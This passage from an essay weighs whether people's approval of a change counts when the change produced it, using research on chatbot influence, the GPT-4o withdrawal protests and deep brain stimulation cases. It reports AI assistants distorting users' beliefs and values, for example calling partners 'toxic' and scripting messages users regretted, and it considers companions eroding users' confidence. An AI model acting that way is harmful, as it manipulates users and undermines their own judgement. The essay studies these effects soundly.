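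Anthropic reports that about one conversation in 1,300 had the potential to severely distort the user's beliefs. The rate was one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases were much more common, at one in 50 to one in 70 for each type. In some of the cases involving value judgements, Claude called someone's partner "toxic" or told users what should matter most to them. Users had usually asked for such verdicts and seldom argued with them.

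These figures measure only the risk of change. A single conversation doesn't reveal what someone valued the day before, so the classifier could not tell whether Claude had replaced a user's judgement or agreed with it. Anthropic also describes about a hundred cases in which people seemed to have acted on their conversations with Claude. In about half, people had come to believe elaborate conspiracy theories or other distortions, and most showed no regret. In the other half, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, for instance to a former partner, and many regretted it immediately. One phrase they used was "it wasn't me", similar to what Sarah said about her behaviour on a dopamine agonist.

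Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more often than to conversations in general. When they appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or a scripted plan, they did so less often than usual. But people who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still gave good ratings, presumably because they still believed it.

Among conversations that users rated, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion grew between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot say why. The models may have changed, users may have begun to trust them with more personal matters, or different people may have started rating conversations.

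### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users reacted as though they had lost someone. *The GPT-4o Shock*, a study of Japanese and English posts from those days, quotes one user who called the old model "a friend of my heart" and said they had cried all morning. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash led OpenAI to temporarily restore GPT-4o for paying users, and protests under the tag #keep4o broke out again when the company moved to retire the model in early 2026.

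Attachment was only one reason people objected to losing the model. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model in about 27 per cent. About 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, and 6 per cent showed both, so roughly two-thirds showed neither. Many users objected to losing a choice they had paid for. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted some 57,000 posts by theme and found that about one in ten concerned users' rights and the governance of AI.

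*Empathy Is Not What Changed* suggests reading the protests as grief rather than a sober judgement that the new model was worse. That reading probably fits the person who cried all morning, but it fits less well for the user who complained that losing GPT-4o without notice hurt business.

The posts show that some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o and that protests continued for months. They can't show that GPT-4o changed what those people wanted, because nobody had measured their wants before they started using it. A regular can be heartbroken when her favourite café closes even if the café never changed her tastes. The protesters were also self-selected, since indifferent users had no reason to post.

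### Whether anyone asked the users

These studies measured different things, and few of the researchers reported asking people whether they approved of having changed.

| Study | What it measured | Last measurement | Evidence of approval or regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, attachment, intentions, one choice about saying goodbye | End of four weeks | 93% enjoyed the study; no reported question about the change |
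| Shi and colleagues, 28-day study | Stated preferences | Day 28 | No reported question |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Beliefs about the chatbot, attachment, stated attitudes | Day 5 | A question about regretting what people had shared or decided |
| Suh and colleagues | Attitudes, reported habits | One year | Questions about losing control of use |
| Rahman and colleagues | Stated value priorities | The next task | No reported question |
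| Sharma and colleagues | Signs in conversations of distorted beliefs, values and actions | No follow-up of individuals | Ratings, and regret that users volunteered |
| *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* | Attachment and demands in public posts | No follow-up of individuals | Users volunteered that they wanted the model back |

Someone can enjoy a month of conversations with a chatbot and still be dismayed to learn that she now prefers them to talking to her sister. Akbulut and colleagues came closer to measuring whether people approve of a study's effects on them by asking about regret, and found that personalisation made no reliable difference to it. But they asked about what people had told the chatbot and decided during the study, and a person can be comfortable with all of that without having noticed that she is less willing to ask a friend for advice.

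A future trial could ask people at the start whether they would mind becoming more attached to a chatbot, then ask again at the end and once more after a month without it. The answers would be especially useful from people like the 23 per cent in the UK trial who grew sadder at parting from the chatbot while liking it less. Their scores don't show whether they feel about their attachment as Tom does about his new love of opera, which he is grateful for, or as Lena does about her urge to bet, which she hates.

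## Whether approval counts when the change produced it

Tom is grateful to the music app that made him love opera. Anyone who loves opera would be, so his gratitude may be just another effect of the app. The Tom who despised opera would have given a different verdict, but we can no longer ask him.

Some treatments avoid this problem. A doctor can switch off a brain stimulator, ask the patient what he thinks of its effects, switch it back on and ask again. If he approves both times, the stimulation alone cannot explain his approval.

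### A nursing home or a psychiatric ward

In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and an implanted device sends current through them. *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man who had received electrodes for advanced Parkinson's disease three years earlier. The stimulation had made him manic, and a mood stabiliser did not help. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. When his doctors adjusted the device, his normal mood and judgement returned, but he could no longer get out of bed. No setting controlled both the mania and the Parkinson's symptoms.

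The patient could live in a nursing home with the stimulation off, clear-headed but severely disabled, or on a long-stay psychiatric ward with it on, manic but reasonably able to move and look after himself. After an ethical review, his doctors let him decide. They considered him competent with the stimulation off, so they relied on the answer he gave in that state. He chose the stimulation and the ward, and they had him legally committed, as he wished.

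In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) points out that this man had experienced both conditions before he chose. L. A. Paul's worry that people cannot know in advance what a transformative experience will be like therefore hardly applied to him. Pugh adds that it matters who controls the change. A cold is also temporary, but nobody can pause it to find out how the patient feels without it.

Other ethicists find the case more troubling. Glannon, in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, considers it paradoxical because the man used his autonomy to choose a treatment that would take that autonomy away. Once manic, he could not competently change his mind. His doctors could partly answer this objection by periodically pausing the stimulation and asking him again whether he wanted it.

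Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, suggests that the patient may have felt more like himself with the stimulator on. If so, respecting his competent judgement could require something different from respecting his authentic self. *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) replies that authenticity is part of autonomy, and that competence alone is a poor guide to whether someone can exercise autonomy. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer is speculating, since only the patient's testimony could show which state felt authentic to him.

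That objection is sound, and it limits what anyone can infer from his choice. He accepted mania because he wanted to be able to move. Taking a well-paid job in a noisy city doesn't show that someone likes noise. He also gave his answer while bedridden, when almost any alternative might have looked attractive. His doctors had good reason to follow his choice of where to live, but that choice would not have given anyone a good reason to help him spend money while he was manic.

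### How well people see their own compulsions

Asking people in both states is useful only if they can answer sensibly in each. Someone with a drug-induced compulsion might not notice what she is doing. To test this, researchers have given the same questionnaire to Parkinson's patients and their caregivers.

*Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Baumann-Vogel, Valko and colleagues, 2015) concluded that patients underestimate their compulsions. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (Staubo, Størset and colleagues, 2026) found no such tendency among people taking pramipexole or ropinirole. An earlier study, *Patient versus informant reporting of ICD symptoms in Parkinson's disease* (2011), checked both patients' and informants' answers against diagnoses made by trained interviewers.

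| Study | Carers who took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Patient versus informant reporting of ICD symptoms in Parkinson's disease* | 71 | Patients' and carers' answers each flagged everyone whom the interviewers diagnosed, and a quarter of those without a disorder |
| Baumann-Vogel and colleagues | 64 | Carers reported more hypersexuality (55% against 17%), dopamine dysregulation syndrome (31% against 3%) and punding (22% against 9%) |
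| Staubo and colleagues | 42 | 20 patients gave themselves higher scores than their carers did, 17 gave lower scores and 5 gave the same |

Patients in the 2015 study had been ill for longer, about 12 years on average compared with fewer than 8 in the 2026 study, which may partly explain the different results. Patients may also have become more aware of the risk. But even in the newer study, patients and carers often disagreed. The typical patient scored 5 on the main questionnaire, yet a patient's score could be as much as 19 points above or below their carer's.

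A carer's account isn't always more reliable than the patient's. In the 2026 study, three patients reported enough sexual symptoms to suggest a disorder, but none of their carers did. Staubo and colleagues suspect that people with the worst compulsions may hide them, out of shame or fear of losing the drug, though these three had admitted theirs on a form.

Patients often don't tell their doctors about their compulsions either. *Recognition, management, and patient perspectives of impulsive-compulsive disorders in Parkinson's disease* surveyed Swedish patients who had reported compulsions to a national register. Only 49 per cent had mentioned them in clinical care, and only 14 per cent said that anyone there had asked. Doctors should not assume that patients who don't mention compulsions are unaware of them.

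But people can describe a behaviour accurately without seeing anything wrong with it. Scanferla and Djamshidian report that many patients do not regard their compulsions as a problem. A woman might truthfully say that she bets every night, and add that she is glad she does. The questionnaires give some reason to believe her about the betting. They are much weaker evidence about whether she is glad, because they compared patients with carers and did not compare the same patients on and off the drug.

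### Three patterns of answers

Suppose a doctor asks a patient two questions, once while the change is in effect and once while it is not. Would she rather live with the change or without it? If her answers to that question differ, which should count?

Her two answers to the first question may agree. For example, a patient may want relief from food noise before she takes semaglutide, while she is on it, and after she has stopped and her appetite has returned. Her approval during treatment then deserves real weight, because she gives the same answer when the drug isn't acting on her. Both answers can also be that the change is bad. If a woman hates her urge to gamble both on ropinirole and off it, an assistant that serves the urge goes against her wishes.

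Agreement shows that the drug did not produce the approval, but something else might have, such as an advertisement years ago that shamed her about her appetite.

She may instead prefer whichever state she is in, as Bob does. Maslen, Pugh and Savulescu (2015), in *The Ethics of Deep Brain Stimulation for the Treatment of Anorexia Nervosa*, imagine a patient who welcomes her new desires and asks for more treatment while the stimulator is on. When it is off, she is horrified and withdraws her consent. They argue that doctors may not simply assume that the patient who wants to get well is the real one, though many people would say so. Calling her wish to be thin a product of her illness risks being circular, because that wish is one of the signs doctors use to diagnose the illness.

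In this pattern, neither answer can show whether the change was good or bad. This counts equally against giving the final say to the preferences a person had before the change or to those they have after it. Maslen and colleagues advise doctors to look at how stable a patient's preferences are over time, on and off stimulation. That helps if the patient's answer wavers in one state, but Bob could be equally firm in both.

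Ruth's deeper values may help her assistant decide which of her preferences to serve. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, distinguish a person's traits from her values and judge authenticity by her values over time. The evidence is limited, but *Clarifying the Normative Significance of ‘Personality Changes’ Following Deep Brain Stimulation* reports that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had stimulation changed in their behaviour but did not seem to change fundamentally in their values. If Ruth cares about keeping her flat whether or not she is taking ropinirole, her assistant can weigh her gambling against that lasting concern. This won't work for everyone. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* reports that some patients in the same group felt more themselves after treatment, while others reported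 changes that seemed alien.

In the third pattern, a person in one state defers to her judgement in the other. A patient on a dopamine agonist might enjoy betting but say she thinks more clearly about money off the drug, and hand her bank cards to her sister. That is strong evidence for her judgement off the drug, because she is acting against a desire she has at that moment. People can also defer to the judgement they would have after a change. A man who dislikes jazz may say he can't judge it until he has learned to follow it.

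Her reason for deferring matters. The man has a good reason, because he expects to know more about jazz later. But an AI companion could wear down a user's confidence until she felt able to make decisions only while talking to it. The companion would then have caused her deference too, so her deference would deserve no more weight than Tom's gratitude.

A few people may always prefer the state they are not in, as Derek does with poetry, so asking him again would only confirm that neither state satisfies him.

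### Problems with asking twice

Untreated Parkinson's disease depletes dopamine and leaves some patients apathetic, so the answer a patient gives without the drug isn't neutral either. A patient who says off her medication that she doesn't care about seeing her friends may be saying so because of the illness. Similarly, hunger makes Alice want the burger, and a full stomach makes it easy for her to swear off burgers.

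The comparison can still work without a neutral state. If Alice is hungry and still wants the assistant to refuse her burgers, her answer is more convincing than the same answer after lunch, because hunger makes her want the burger. In general, giving the same answer in two states is most convincing when each state would bias the person in a different direction.

Memory and withdrawal also affect the second answer. Someone coming off a dopamine agonist may be anxious and depressed, and ask for the drug back just to feel better. Someone whose mania has passed may remember mainly the debts it left, or mainly how marvellous it felt. It helps to wait for withdrawal to pass and to ask more than once. A patient could also record a message in each state to play back in the other, so that she would not have to rely on memory.

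People may also agree to a change to avoid the alternative. Maslen and colleagues point out that a patient with anorexia might agree to a brain implant mainly because she believes doctors will otherwise force-feed her. Her agreement would then be weak evidence that she wanted the change.

The greatest difficulty is that some changes don't reverse. Even brain stimulation, which can be switched off, can have lasting effects. Pugh describes two patients who developed epilepsy after stimulation for chronic pain. He also describes a study of people with movement disorders who kept the benefits after their devices were turned off. They had received stimulation for more than four and a half years, and the researchers suggested that their brains might have reorganised. Switching off a device after that long may not restore the earlier self, so the person asked whether they approve of the change may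 be someone new, shaped by years of treatment but no longer receiving it.

Many of the changes an AI could make would last after a person stopped using it. A man who stops using a chatbot keeps what he learned from it, and he doesn't automatically get back the friends he stopped calling. A break can show whether he still approves of the changes once the system has stopped acting on him, but not what he would have thought if he had never used it.

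### A trial with a month off

A trial of AI companions could make this comparison with people who don't already use one. Half of them, chosen at random, would talk to a companion daily for a month and then go without it for a month. The other half would go without first. Reversing the order would help show whether people favour whichever state they were in last.

Participants would answer the same questions at the start, at the end of each month and a few days into any break, when they would probably miss the companion most. They would say whether they would rather talk over a problem with an AI or a friend, whether they are glad or sorry to have that preference, whether they want the companion next month, and which answer should count if they change their mind. In the third month they would get what they had just chosen, so the choice would have consequences. A friend of each participant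 could also report any changes, though the Parkinson's studies suggest treating the friend's report as additional evidence and not as decisive.

A trial of this kind looks feasible, since Kirk and colleagues kept 89 per cent of participants to the end of their month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots. A third of their participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year, mostly through general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The month off would therefore have to cover every chatbot, or people would switch to another.

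Participants would know when they were having a month off, and their expectations could affect their answers. Researchers could partly address this with Kirk and colleagues' method of adjusting a model's warmth. If participants consented beforehand, researchers could change a companion from warm to cold without saying when. Medicine has a precedent in a double-blind trial of apathy, to which Parkinson Vereniging's *Proefpersoneninformatie voor deelname aan medisch-wetenschappelijk onderzoek* invites patients. Each patient receives stimulation in two parts of the same brain region at different times.

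Researchers would also have to allow for ordinary inconsistency, like that in the kidney study. Suppose a participant whose view never changes gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, at random. The chance that her answers in the two states will differ is

2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18 per cent

Nearly one participant in five would appear to have changed her mind when she had not. If researchers asked three times in each state and took the majority answer, the chance of an error in each state would fall to 2.8 per cent, and the chance of a false difference between the states would fall to about 5 per cent.

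To test whether the history of a preference matters to people, researchers could tell a random half of the participants, at the end of the month with the companion, exactly how its designers had made it appealing. Each of the main positions would then face a result that counted against it:

| Whose preferences count | A result that would count against this view |
|---|---|
| Those people have now | People keep choosing the companion each evening but, both with it and without it, wish they didn't want to |
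| Those from before the change | People who objected at the start come to approve, and still approve after a month without it |
| Those from after the change | People approve while using the companion, but their approval disappears during the break |
| Those they endorse on reflection | People think carefully in both states, with the same information, and firmly endorse opposite answers |
| Those that formed properly | People who learn how the companion influenced them approve just as much as people who don't |
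| None as the final standard | A companion that follows agreed standards leaves people worse off by their own judgement in both states |

Each of these results would make one of the views harder to defend but wouldn't refute it, because what people approve of doesn't settle what an assistant ought to do. Someone who thinks history matters could still say that the participants were wrong not to mind how the companion had influenced them. But someone who defends serving present preferences would have to explain why a companion should keep offering a lonely man another hour of conversation when he has said, both while using it and while away from it, that he wishes he didn't want one.
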